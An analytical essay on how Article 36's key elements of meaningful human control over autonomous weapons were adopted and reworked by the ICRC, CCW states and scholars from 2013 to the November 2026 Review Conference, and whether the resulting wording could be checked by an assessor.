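# Article 36's key elements of meaningful human control: what they say, who used them and whether they can be checked

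## What did the International Committee of the Red Cross do with the elements?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Much of the discussion has turned on a phrase from Article 36, a UK non-governmental organisation, which called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, an attack is the unit of military action to which a commander's legal judgements apply.

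Between 2013 and 2016 Article 36 listed what this control requires. In April 2013 it asked for adequate information, a positive action by a person, and accountability. In April 2016 it set out four key elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability. Whether these elements can work as rules depends on whether an assessor, such as an investigator or a court, could tell from evidence that a weapon or an attack met them.

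Lists of what human control over weapons requires multiplied after 2013, so similarity between two of them is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other. Uptake can be sorted into three grades. In a citation, the later writer names Article 36 or one of its papers. This shows that the writer knew of Article 36's work, but the writer may already have held the idea and added the footnote as a courtesy. In shared wording, the writer repeats a distinctive phrase, such as "meaningful human control", without naming a source. The phrase probably came from Article 36, perhaps through several other texts. The weakest grade is a parallel, meaning similar content in different words, which two writers could have reached separately.

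Parallels are common because most writers start from the same law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target, choose weapons with care for civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it would break the rules. A lawyer working from that text will ask for information, judgement and a way to stop the attack, even without having heard of the organisation Article 36.

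The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) knew the phrase "meaningful human control" by 2014. In March of that year it brought together experts from 21 states and 13 individual experts in Geneva. The list of participants includes nobody from Article 36. In its report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the ICRC noted that participants recognised the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets but had "less clarity on what would constitute 'meaningful human control'". Two months after the meeting, in a statement to the CCW, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the ICRC confined the subject to weapons that independently select and attack targets, which excluded remotely controlled ones.

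### The two lists of April 2016

Article 36 wrote its paper on the key elements for the CCW meeting of 11 to 15 April 2016. The ICRC submitted *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) to the same meeting. In it, the ICRC listed five considerations "that have been suggested", without saying who had suggested them. The table compares these with the four elements as Richard Moyes of Article 36 worded them in a talk to the ICRC the month before the meeting.

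| Element | Article 36 | ICRC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Predictability and reliability of the weapon "in its intended or expected circumstances of use" | The ICRC leaves out transparency and writes in the circumstances of use |
| Information | Accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use | Knowledge and accurate information about the weapon's functioning and the context of use | The ICRC leaves out the outcome sought |
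| Action and intervention | Timely human judgement and action, and the potential for timely intervention | Human intervention during development, deployment and use | The ICRC drops "timely" and counts development as well as use |
| Accountability | A framework that covers the commander and the wider system behind the weapon | Accountability for the weapon's functioning after its use | The ICRC looks only at the aftermath |

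The difference on technology is mostly one of wording, since Moyes also held that predictability depends more on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings than on the weapon alone. The omission of "outcome sought" is more serious, because without a record of what the commander wanted, nobody can tell whether the weapon achieved it.

Article 36 and the ICRC differed most on intervention. Article 36 used the word to mean stopping a weapon that is already operating. The ICRC applied it to the weapon's whole life cycle, so a programmer's choices, made perhaps years before an attack, also count as human intervention. The ICRC saw the difficulty and asked whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control once the weapon is selecting targets. Elsewhere in its paper, it did list the ability to deactivate a weapon as one of eight features that bear on lawful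 use, and it treated that ability as a way of reducing risk.

Another difference between the lists is that Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack, whereas the ICRC's items describe a weapon system. The ICRC had not yet settled whether a person must apply judgement to every attack. Neither organisation said how much control was enough. The ICRC asked what level of reliability and predictability was necessary, and added that no standard methods existed for testing either. Moyes conceded that it was unclear how much a commander must know about the area of an attack.

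Article 36 clearly influenced the ICRC's list on information, action and accountability. The ICRC held a second expert meeting at Versoix, Switzerland, on 15 and 16 March 2016 and sent participants a background paper in advance. It printed that paper in August in its report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The paper gives the five items in the same words the ICRC used in April, but with sources. One footnote credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control". Another credits Article 36's April 2013 paper with three elements: reliable information, human action and accountability. That footnote also cites a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which asked for informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, and a 2014 paper by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which named predictability and limits of space and time.

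On predictability and reliability, the ICRC's list only parallels Article 36's elements. The ICRC did not credit Article 36 with either, and it had reported in 2014 that greater autonomy would make robotic systems less predictable. The influence may have run the other way. Moyes spoke at Versoix, so he presumably received the background paper before Article 36 issued its four headings in April, and the programme for his session already included questions about "predictability, reliability, human intervention, information, accountability mechanisms". His talk does not seem to have influenced the ICRC's list, because the ICRC's April paper omits information on the military objective, the first item in its summary of the talk. All of this is tentative, since the ICRC printed an edited version of the background paper and may have added some of the footnotes after the meeting.

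### From elements to rules

In 2016 the ICRC wanted states to work out the parameters of human control. But Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, told a London audience that April that "we are not calling for an outright ban", according to *Autonomous weapons systems*, the ICRC's account of her speech.

Accountability was the first element whose role changed. In April 2018 the ICRC published a paper on ethics. According to the summary in L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, the ICRC argued that only constraints on a weapon's autonomy can secure human control, and that human control is necessary to safeguard dignity, ensure accountability and assign moral responsibility. The 2016 list had included accountability as part of control, but the ICRC now treated it as something that control makes possible. The background paper for Versoix had already mentioned this view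 as an argument that some people made. On this view, an assessor can judge whether a commander had control without looking at accountability.

The ICRC went on to treat the elements as practical matters. In a CCW statement of March 2019, it called for limits on autonomy based on the "practical elements of human control" and referred states to a working paper it had submitted the previous November. In a technical paper, the ICRC (2019) wrote that to intervene, a person supervising an autonomous system needs situational awareness, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or physical controls. An assessor could inspect the mechanism directly, but the ICRC did not say how much time is enough. A study it published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2020 added another list of controls.

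On 12 May 2021 the ICRC turned its considerations into proposed law. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapon systems that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to restrict all others (ICRC, 2021). It added that common policy standards and guidance on good practice could complement new legal rules. It presented the same proposal to the CCW in March 2024 in *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (ICRC, 2024).

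The ICRC's December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sets out the reasoning most fully. In it, Article 36's technology element and part of its information element become a prohibition. The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon system whose design or use does not let the user understand, predict and explain its functioning and effects. Users have to know how the sensors work, how the weapon might err, and what its target profile is, meaning the sensor data, such as a heat signature, that it treats as indicating a target. The ICRC expects weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, to fail this test.

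The rest of the information element has become a set of limits on use. The user of an autonomous weapon system does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC therefore infers that the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. Nobody can do that for a large area over a long period, since civilians move about and circumstances change. For this reason the ICRC wants limits on how long and over how large an area the weapon operates, and on how many engagements it carries out. It would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Moyes had already argued in 2016 that a larger area and a longer duration mean less predictability and so less control.

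This similarity does not establish influence, because the ICRC derives the limits from the legal rules on distinction (attack only military targets), proportionality (cause no civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precautions, and it had other models at hand. Armed forces already use most autonomous weapon systems against objects such as missiles and radars, usually away from civilians and supervised by an operator who can cancel an attack. A speaker at Versoix had described one such system, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The commander decides when to activate it, watches it operate and can switch it off at any time. The ICRC also drew on the law of mines. As early as 1907, states required certain sea mines to become harmless once the user had lost control of them, and a 1996 CCW protocol restricts how long some landmines may remain active.

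The ICRC kept intervention as a duty but added an exception. Under its rule, states must ensure "to the maximum extent feasible" that a user can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, so a weapon that nobody can recall could still be lawful. Article 36 had been stricter about weapons that operate over longer periods, for which Moyes called a clear capacity for timely intervention necessary.

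The ICRC dropped accountability as an element. It repeats that humans remain accountable for their legal judgements, but treats the difficulty of holding users to account for harm as outside the scope of its position paper and refers readers to a 2022 study from the Stockholm institute.

### The wording of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017, had a draft report with elements for a possible instrument. The ICRC published its response, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), on 28 August. It called the elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and asked states to keep several paragraphs intact. On prediction, it endorsed a ban on using autonomous weapon systems where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" (international humanitarian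 law). It also endorsed a requirement that the identification, selection and engagement functions be "adequately predictable and reliable", along with testing in realistic and variable environments.

The ICRC offered no new wording on intervention. Its most recent wording is in the position paper, under which a user must be able "in a timely manner, to intervene and, where appropriate, deactivate operation of the AWS". The ICRC backed the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control, including four specific measures, and insisted that states keep the current level of detail. Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on the draft in September, listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize the autonomous weapon system" among its control measures.

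None of this wording sets a threshold for predictability. "Adequately" leaves open how predictable a weapon must be, and "as required by IHL" refers back to law that does not settle the question. The position paper's standard, that users predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", relies on judgement rather than measurement. In August, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC similarly described the unpredictable weapons that states should ban as those whose operators "cannot adequately predict, anticipate the effects of the use of force", as quoted by Al-Monitor (2026).

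There is a case for not setting a figure. Humanitarian law relies on terms such as "feasible" and "excessive" throughout, and what counts as adequate prediction depends on the setting. In 2016 the ICRC itself contrasted a stationary missile defence with one task in an uncluttered environment with a mobile weapon with several tasks in a cluttered one, and a single figure would suit both badly. But states have written numbers into weapons law before. To fall outside the ban in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a weapon must, among other conditions, contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, which anyone with access to the weapon can count. The ICRC cites that rule as a possible baseline, yet it proposes no number when it asks for a limit on the number of engagements. Ten years later, it has still not answered its 2016 question about what level of predictability and reliability is necessary.

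The two additions that the ICRC asked for in August do not come from the four elements of 2016, but they are easier to check. One would ban weapons that are designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict use to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier versions of the Group's draft, known as the rolling text, contained that restriction. The ICRC wants it back because other kinds of objects can lose their military character before the weapon strikes, as when a civilian bus carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its route. An assessor who could examine the target profile could check whether it represents a tank or a person.

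The August paper mentions accountability only in passing, in a sentence about human rights law and policing. The draft that the ICRC endorsed requires traceability, which could help an investigator reconstruct an attack, but the ICRC discusses traceability as a safeguard against indiscriminate weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report a week later, on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

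On 13 November the ICRC (2026) published its recommendations for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Five days later, in the title of its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urged states to act without delay to keep "meaningful human control over the use of force". The term "meaningful human control" is Article 36's, as the ICRC had acknowledged in a 2016 footnote. But Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, and humanitarian law assigns particular judgements about each attack to particular people. "The use of force" is a wider term that also covers policing and does not specify a unit to which such judgements apply.

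## What did states take from them?

States argued over the phrase "meaningful human control" for more than a decade and replaced it with other words in their joint drafts. Much of what Article 36 had listed under the phrase still appears in those drafts, without any mention of the organisation or its papers. By the grades of evidence applied to the ICRC, most of these similarities count as parallels.

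### Rival words for human control

At the first CCW meeting of experts, in May 2014, Norway said it was worried about weapons that attack without meaningful human control. The chair reported that some delegations found the notion useful and others thought it needed more work. Austria submitted a working paper on the concept in 2015. In October of that year, two advisory bodies to the Dutch government used the phrase in the title of their report on autonomous weapons, and the government accepted it as policy in 2016.

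Article 36's full formula, control over individual attacks, had less support. These states mostly spoke of control over weapons, over targeting or over the decision to use force, without specifying whether it had to apply to each attack. Poland suggested in 2015 that meaningful human control be understood as a form of state control, which would shift attention from the commander of one attack to the government that fields the weapon.

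Other states preferred different terms. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive came out before Article 36's first paper on control, so its wording was not taken from the group's phrase. American officials defended "appropriate" as flexible, arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and setting. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration under which people would keep "sufficient" control over the lethal weapons they use. South Africa used "necessary". In 2022 the United Kingdom settled on "context-appropriate human involvement", and added that real-time human supervision could in some cases unnecessarily limit a weapon's performance.

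"Sufficient", "necessary" and "meaningful" have no defined thresholds, so the choice between them makes little difference. The nouns "control", "judgement" and "involvement" differ more in meaning. A commander can exercise judgement once, when deciding to launch, and have no control over anything that follows. "Involvement" is broader still, and could include the development work that the ICRC's 2016 list counted as intervention.

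The Netherlands adopted Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" but left out the potential for timely intervention. In a 2017 working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, it argued that meaningful human control is not a new standard, because it already follows from existing law. A commander who applies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions is exercising it. On the Dutch view, people exercise this control in a "wider loop" when they choose the weapon, set the criteria for targets and estimate the harm to civilians before launch. The Dutch working definition of an autonomous weapon assumed that nobody could stop the attack once it had begun.

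Article 36 also read a need for human control out of humanitarian law, since the law addresses its rules on attacks to people. But the law does not fix how large or how long an attack may be, so a state could treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, approve it once and maintain that it had complied. Article 36 therefore wanted states to write the requirement down and agree on its content, instead of leaving each government to interpret the law for itself. The Dutch argument has a practical advantage because a standard already contained in the law binds every state now, including those that would never sign a new treaty. But it leaves governments that read the law differently with no common text to settle the matter. The disagreement over whether to rely on existing law or write the requirement down ran through all the drafting that followed.

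### From the guiding principles to the rolling text

The eleven guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019 avoided the dispute over what to call the human role. The principle on that role refers to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The word "control" appears only in the military expression "a responsible chain of human command and control". On accountability, the parties agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this passage as the common ground for later debate. Accountability was the only one of the four elements that every party had clearly accepted by 2019.

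The Group's next substantive report, in 2023, came closer to the element of action. According to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), from the online digital policy observatory Digital Watch, states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. The Group also asked them, where necessary, to limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. Richard Moyes of Article 36 had used those limits to link time and space to control in 2016.

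Later in 2023 the CCW's parties gave the Group a new task for 2024 to 2026, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used the rolling text for this and revised it after each round of comments. Article 36 took part from the outset. Its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), which Elizabeth Minor and Moyes wrote directly onto the chair's draft, circulated informally to help delegations with their talking points. ("GGE" is the Group, and "LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The organisation could have influenced the clauses this way, but the document does not show that any delegation used its suggestions.

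An early version of the GGE on LAWS's rolling text would have made human control a legal requirement in its own right, but a later version did not. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the text of November 2024 would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapon comply with international law. A lack of human control would have been enough to make a weapon unlawful under the 2024 wording, but under the 2025 wording an assessor would also have to show that the weapon or its use breaks some other rule. The 2025 wording is close to the Dutch position of 2017, which treats human control as a means of complying with existing law and not as an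 additional requirement.

The new expression looks like a compromise. It combines "judgement", the American term, with "context-appropriate", the British one, and "control", which Article 36 and the campaigners had pressed for. It drops "meaningful", although Mexico and others kept using that word in debate.

### The four elements in the draft clauses

The December 2025 text gives the clauses in full, and the table places them beside Article 36's elements. All the clauses were provisional, because the Group treated nothing as having reached consensus until everything had.

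| Element | Clauses of December 2025 | Without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited"; no significant change to mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention; testing, including realistic simulations | Any stated requirement of predictability or reliability |
| Information | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects to be understood; training and instructions; a human assessment of legal obligations; understandable interfaces | The outcome that the commander seeks; up-to-date information on the place of attack |
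| Action and intervention | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A person able to intervene in every case; the individual attack as the unit of control |
| Accountability | Responsibility stays with states, parties to a conflict and individuals; a responsible chain of human command and control; mechanisms for investigation and reporting | Records from which an investigator could reconstruct an attack |

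The first words on Article 36's list, "predictable" and "reliable", are not in the December text. The chair added them to the draft report of July 2026, along with "traceable" and "explainable", and the Group argued about the four words until the last days of its final session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript with no official status, so its wording of remarks may be inexact, but the positions are clear enough.

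On 2 September the United Kingdom said that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning. It took "traceable" to refer to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind a system's output, which it thought close to explainability, and it suggested keeping only "explainable" in that sentence. The chair's revised draft, circulated the next morning, instead kept "traceable" and left out "explainable". In the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Chile, Pakistan, Peru, Austria and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss of "explainable". The United States preferred to delete the whole clause, though it was willing to work with the concepts given more time. Israel supported deletion because it could not see what standard the terms set or how they related to compliance with humanitarian law.

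Turkey objected to the standard itself. Its delegate argued that absolute predictability is not realistic for systems that learn, and that the clause, read literally, might demand a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". Turkey asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Australia and Singapore had made similar requests the day before. Pakistan answered that it did not seek absolute predictability, but that nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects if its behaviour is unpredictable. Switzerland made the same point by asking how a force can assess collateral damage with a system whose effects it cannot predict.

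The two sides were closer than the tone suggests, since nobody defended unpredictable weapons or asked for certainty. Like the ICRC, neither side had a threshold. The most concrete suggestion came from an observer, Nottingham University, whose representative proposed defining reliability as the "probability of correct function" and traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An assessor could measure that probability and inspect those records, but the proposal set no minimum probability.

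In its clauses on information, the December text said states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". According to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting on 3 September, the chair told delegations that an understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the revised draft would instead ensure that these things can be understood. This moved the duty from what the user knew to the weapon and its documentation. That makes it easier to check, because an assessor can read a manual or test an interface, but a commander who never opened the manual would no longer fall short of it. Article 36 had asked that the person using the weapon have accurate information.

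The December text does not require a record of what the commander wanted to achieve, the same item the ICRC left out in 2016. It covers information about the place of attack only indirectly, through its general reference to precautions in attack. Its clause on understanding concerns "expected use" and "different circumstances", both of which can be settled long before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

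States gave the element of action and intervention the most detailed clauses but the weakest verbs. They "should" ensure human judgement and control through a list of measures introduced by "inter alia". An assessor could find the limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements in a mission plan, once someone had set the figures. Either timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism with no person involved satisfies the clause on stopping the weapon, so Article 36's potential for timely intervention is one permitted option among several.

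In this text, control applies to "the use and effects" of a weapon and to "the scale of the operation", rather than to individual attacks. The closest it comes to control over each attack is the limit on how many engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. A limit of one would amount to approval of each strike, but the Group proposed no number.

By 3 September the chair had added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement. Sri Lanka said this would turn "an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference", and might excuse unmonitored attacks during intense fighting because monitoring was not feasible. Stop Killer Robots feared that states could now pick and choose among the measures. Humanitarian law, though, already requires only feasible precautions, and a drafter seeking every delegation's agreement would naturally choose a term that military lawyers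 know. But in the law on precautions the word limits how much care an attacker must take, whereas here it could mean that no person exercises judgement at all.

The provisions on accountability kept the strongest language. In the December text, states "must" ensure individual accountability and "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. States were more willing to commit to consequences after an attack than to control before it. But the last draft weakened the second requirement by removing the words on investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The United Kingdom pointed out that this left the sentence without an object. The United States wanted "need to" in place of "must" because it did not regard the duty as existing law. Russia wanted "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must".

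Delegations also understood "accountable" differently. The United States asked whether it was a synonym for "responsible" or referred to holding violators to account. Pakistan brought the discussion back to technology, arguing that accountability cannot work without traceability. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, that meaningful accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". The states' text has no such condition, so a government could in principle punish a commander for a strike that the commander had no means of stopping.

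### What the last drafts lost

The largest deletion was a paragraph in the December text under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair removed it on 3 September. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. The day before, Ukraine had asked whether the paragraph was meant to match the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction or to create another standard whose limits nobody had worked out.

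Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and Chile regretted the deletion, and several said that any later negotiation must return to the subject. The remaining bans concern use, so a state could build and sell a weapon over which no lawful control is possible without breaching the text until someone fired it. A report on control over attacks might do without the deleted paragraph, but a treaty meant to keep these weapons out of circulation would need one like it.

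The limit on targets had been dropped earlier. The December text would have restricted autonomous weapon systems to targeting "military objects", but the July draft left out this restriction, and the ICRC then asked states to restore it.

Delegates argued over single words because they disagreed about what kind of text they were writing. Russia proposed replacing "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used". It called the change purely stylistic and argued that the language of prohibition did not suit a report, and India sympathised. Norway conceded that the two versions mean more or less the same, but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it supports the two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapon systems outright and regulate the rest. Switzerland pointed out that the CCW's preamble already refers to prohibition.

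The United States wanted the measures on understanding, testing and bias to state that their purpose was to promote compliance with humanitarian law. Ireland and Pakistan were open to that. So was Switzerland, but it noted that the measures were framed as "should" and so might usefully go further than existing law. This raised the Dutch question of 2017 again. If human control only serves compliance, a state that can comply by other means needs less of it, but if human control is valuable in itself, it is needed however accurate the machine is.

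The paragraphs on human judgement and control were still open on the evening of 3 September, when the chair took them into an informal session that Stop Killer Robots could not attend. By then, most delegations had urged the others not to change the text. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone", and Norway called that zone razor-thin. The Group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Human Rights Watch judged that the report does not reflect all the Group's progress but gives states a sufficient foundation for negotiating.

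The adopted text also settled which weapons the clauses on control would cover, after years of shifting language. In November 2024, the Group had provisionally described a system able to "identify and/or select" targets and engage them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the adopted paragraph, the weapons and technology "operating together" must be able to identify, select and engage targets, with a fatal result and no operator stepping in. This narrows the category by excluding machines that can identify or select targets but not both.

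In EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari wrote that the same sentence had become broader. Earlier drafts required components to be functionally integrated, while "operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one engagement to the next, so one cannot always determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. The chair held that the new words mean the same as the old ones. If Sari is right, the problem affects Article 36's first two elements, because a commander cannot have accurate information about a system whose components are not yet fixed.

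### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group could only make recommendations, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, would decide what to do with its text. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a larger number in favour of binding rules. The two figures measure different things, since a state can want a treaty without wanting this text as its basis.

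The conference closed after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. States pledged further discussions to develop new rules within two years but left open whether those rules would be legally binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules. Russia's procedural objections had also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words.

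Governments and campaigners described the result differently. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward, in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, was a Swiss ambassador, so the ministry had reason to present it well. Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions fit, because states moved from collecting elements to working on an instrument but left its most contested feature undecided. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding ban by 2026 on systems that function without human control or oversight, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

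Those who want binding rules object first to the wording. As long as states "should" take measures "inter alia", a government can ignore any one of them without breaking a commitment. In September, Stop Killer Robots asked that the essential measures become "obligations, not options". The ICRC adds that existing law has gaps, above all because it doesn't specifically ban autonomous weapons that target people. Reuters also reported growing alarm over the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and many rights groups fear that in two more years the technology will overtake the diplomacy.

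There are also serious arguments against a treaty. Humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and the United States has argued since 2018 that autonomous functions could help forces strike more accurately and spare civilians, which a premature ban might prevent. A single set of rules is also hard to apply to states with different existing obligations. Turkey objected in September to language taken from Additional Protocol I, including on the legal review of new weapons, because it has never joined that treaty. Russia maintained that states already take the Group's earlier understandings into account at national level. A treaty that the largest arms producers refuse to join would not restrict their weapons.

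The argument that existing law is enough would be stronger if its defenders agreed on what that law says. On 3 September the United States and Russia, which both oppose binding rules, could not agree on whether to write that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States had the narrow concern that some rules on mines or incendiary weapons depend on the technology. Russia read the phrase differently, and the chair had to set the sentence aside. Their dispute supports Article 36's reply to the Netherlands that states need a common text.

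However, a binding text would not by itself make the elements checkable. "Adequately reliable" would be as vague in a treaty as in a report, and states could put exact figures for duration or engagements in a voluntary document. Legal force determines what happens when a state falls short, but an assessor needs precise wording to establish that it has.

The new talks remain within the CCW, where all 128 parties decide by consensus, so any state that opposed binding rules in November can block them in 2028. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should prepare to consider a process outside the CCW. States negotiated the earlier bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW after its consensus process failed to produce them, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty.

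## How did scholars and campaigners rework them?

Unlike states, most scholars who wrote about meaningful human control named Article 36 as the source of the phrase. Several copied out one of its lists, and a few worked with Richard Moyes. Most of their use therefore counts as citation, the strongest of the three grades. But almost all of them changed the list, mainly because they disagreed about what human control is for. Some wanted it to help armed forces obey existing law, while others wanted it to keep someone answerable or to stop machines from deciding who dies.

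### Control over what?

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a meeting on the concept in May 2014, and Moyes took part. The meeting contributed to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which noted that others were repeating Article 36's phrase without its ending, "over individual attacks". Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (identifying, selecting and applying force to targets) or over each attack. UNIDIR accepted all three readings as possible but wanted anyone using the phrase to make clear which they meant.

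A loitering munition circles an area until it detects a target. If the requirement for control applies to the weapon system, careful design and testing might satisfy it years before a war. If it applies to the critical functions, someone has to take part in selecting and striking every target. Control over individual attacks lies between the two, because a commander can approve several strikes as one attack, as long as the attack is limited in time and space. To check control, an assessor would need test reports for the system, a log of engagements for the critical functions, and the commander's plan for the attack.

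UNIDIR kept Article 36's emphasis on information. The first of its eight parameters was the operator's and commander's understanding of the weapon and the target area. The others were limits on space, limits on time, predictability, whether the weapon targets objects or people, whether it is stationary or mobile, the standard of legal compliance, and verification. UNIDIR left out Article 36's 2013 requirement for positive action by a person and covered accountability only under other headings.

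The additions raised practical doubts. A crew could get round a time limit by reactivating the weapon whenever the period expired, and it was unclear how anyone would verify that a weapon out of radio contact had stopped operating autonomously. UNIDIR also distinguished predictable behaviour from predictable results, since a weapon may behave exactly as its designers expected and still surprise the commander who uses it in a city.

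UNIDIR set no thresholds, because it wanted to help states structure their discussion and did not regard the concept as a solution. It also asked whether human control is equally necessary at every stage of an attack, from gathering intelligence to the final decision. Four years later, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof centred an objection on that question.

### Three components from current practice

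In the United States, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS wanted a definition that matched how soldiers use weapons. Their 2015 paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, quoted Article 36's 2013 list of information, action and accountability and set it beside a stricter list issued in May 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who favour limits on military robots. ICRAC required full awareness of the target area, active thought with time to deliberate, and a means of quickly aborting the attack.

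Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components of their own:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Proper design, testing and training ensure effective control over the weapon's use.

They kept Article 36's pairing of information with deliberate action, and preferred its word "adequate" to ICRAC's "full". They added design, testing and training. They removed accountability from the list of elements and made it one of three problems that control should solve, along with moral responsibility and the danger of weapons that nobody can control. The ICRC made much the same change to accountability in 2018.

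Horowitz and Scharre arrived at this list by looking at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre judged that people exercise meaningful control in all these cases, and that a definition which ruled out uncontroversial weapons would be impractical. They therefore rejected any general duty to be able to recall a weapon, since even a thrown rock cannot be recalled. A year later, Article 36 added "a potential for timely intervention" to its list, though mainly with weapons that operate for longer periods in mind.

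This method assumes what an assessor would want to find out, because no weapon in ordinary use can fail if present practice defines control. Heather Roff, a researcher who worked out the four elements with Moyes, was more cautious. Their 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, left open how far current practice should shape expectations, since people already have limited control over some existing systems. Horowitz and Scharre had a practical reason for their choice, because governments are unlikely to adopt a rule that outlaws weapons they have used for decades without controversy.

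The third component is also partly circular, since it calls for testing and training that ensure "effective control". But armed forces usually keep records of tests and courses, so an assessor could check this addition more easily than what an operator knew.

### A floor under the definition

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American law scholar Rebecca Crootof reproduced Article 36's four elements of 2016 unchanged, alongside lists from ICRAC, CNAS and the ICRC. She thought such lists were productive but doubted that they would end the argument, because states would stop disputing "meaningful" and start disputing "sufficient information" or "proper training".

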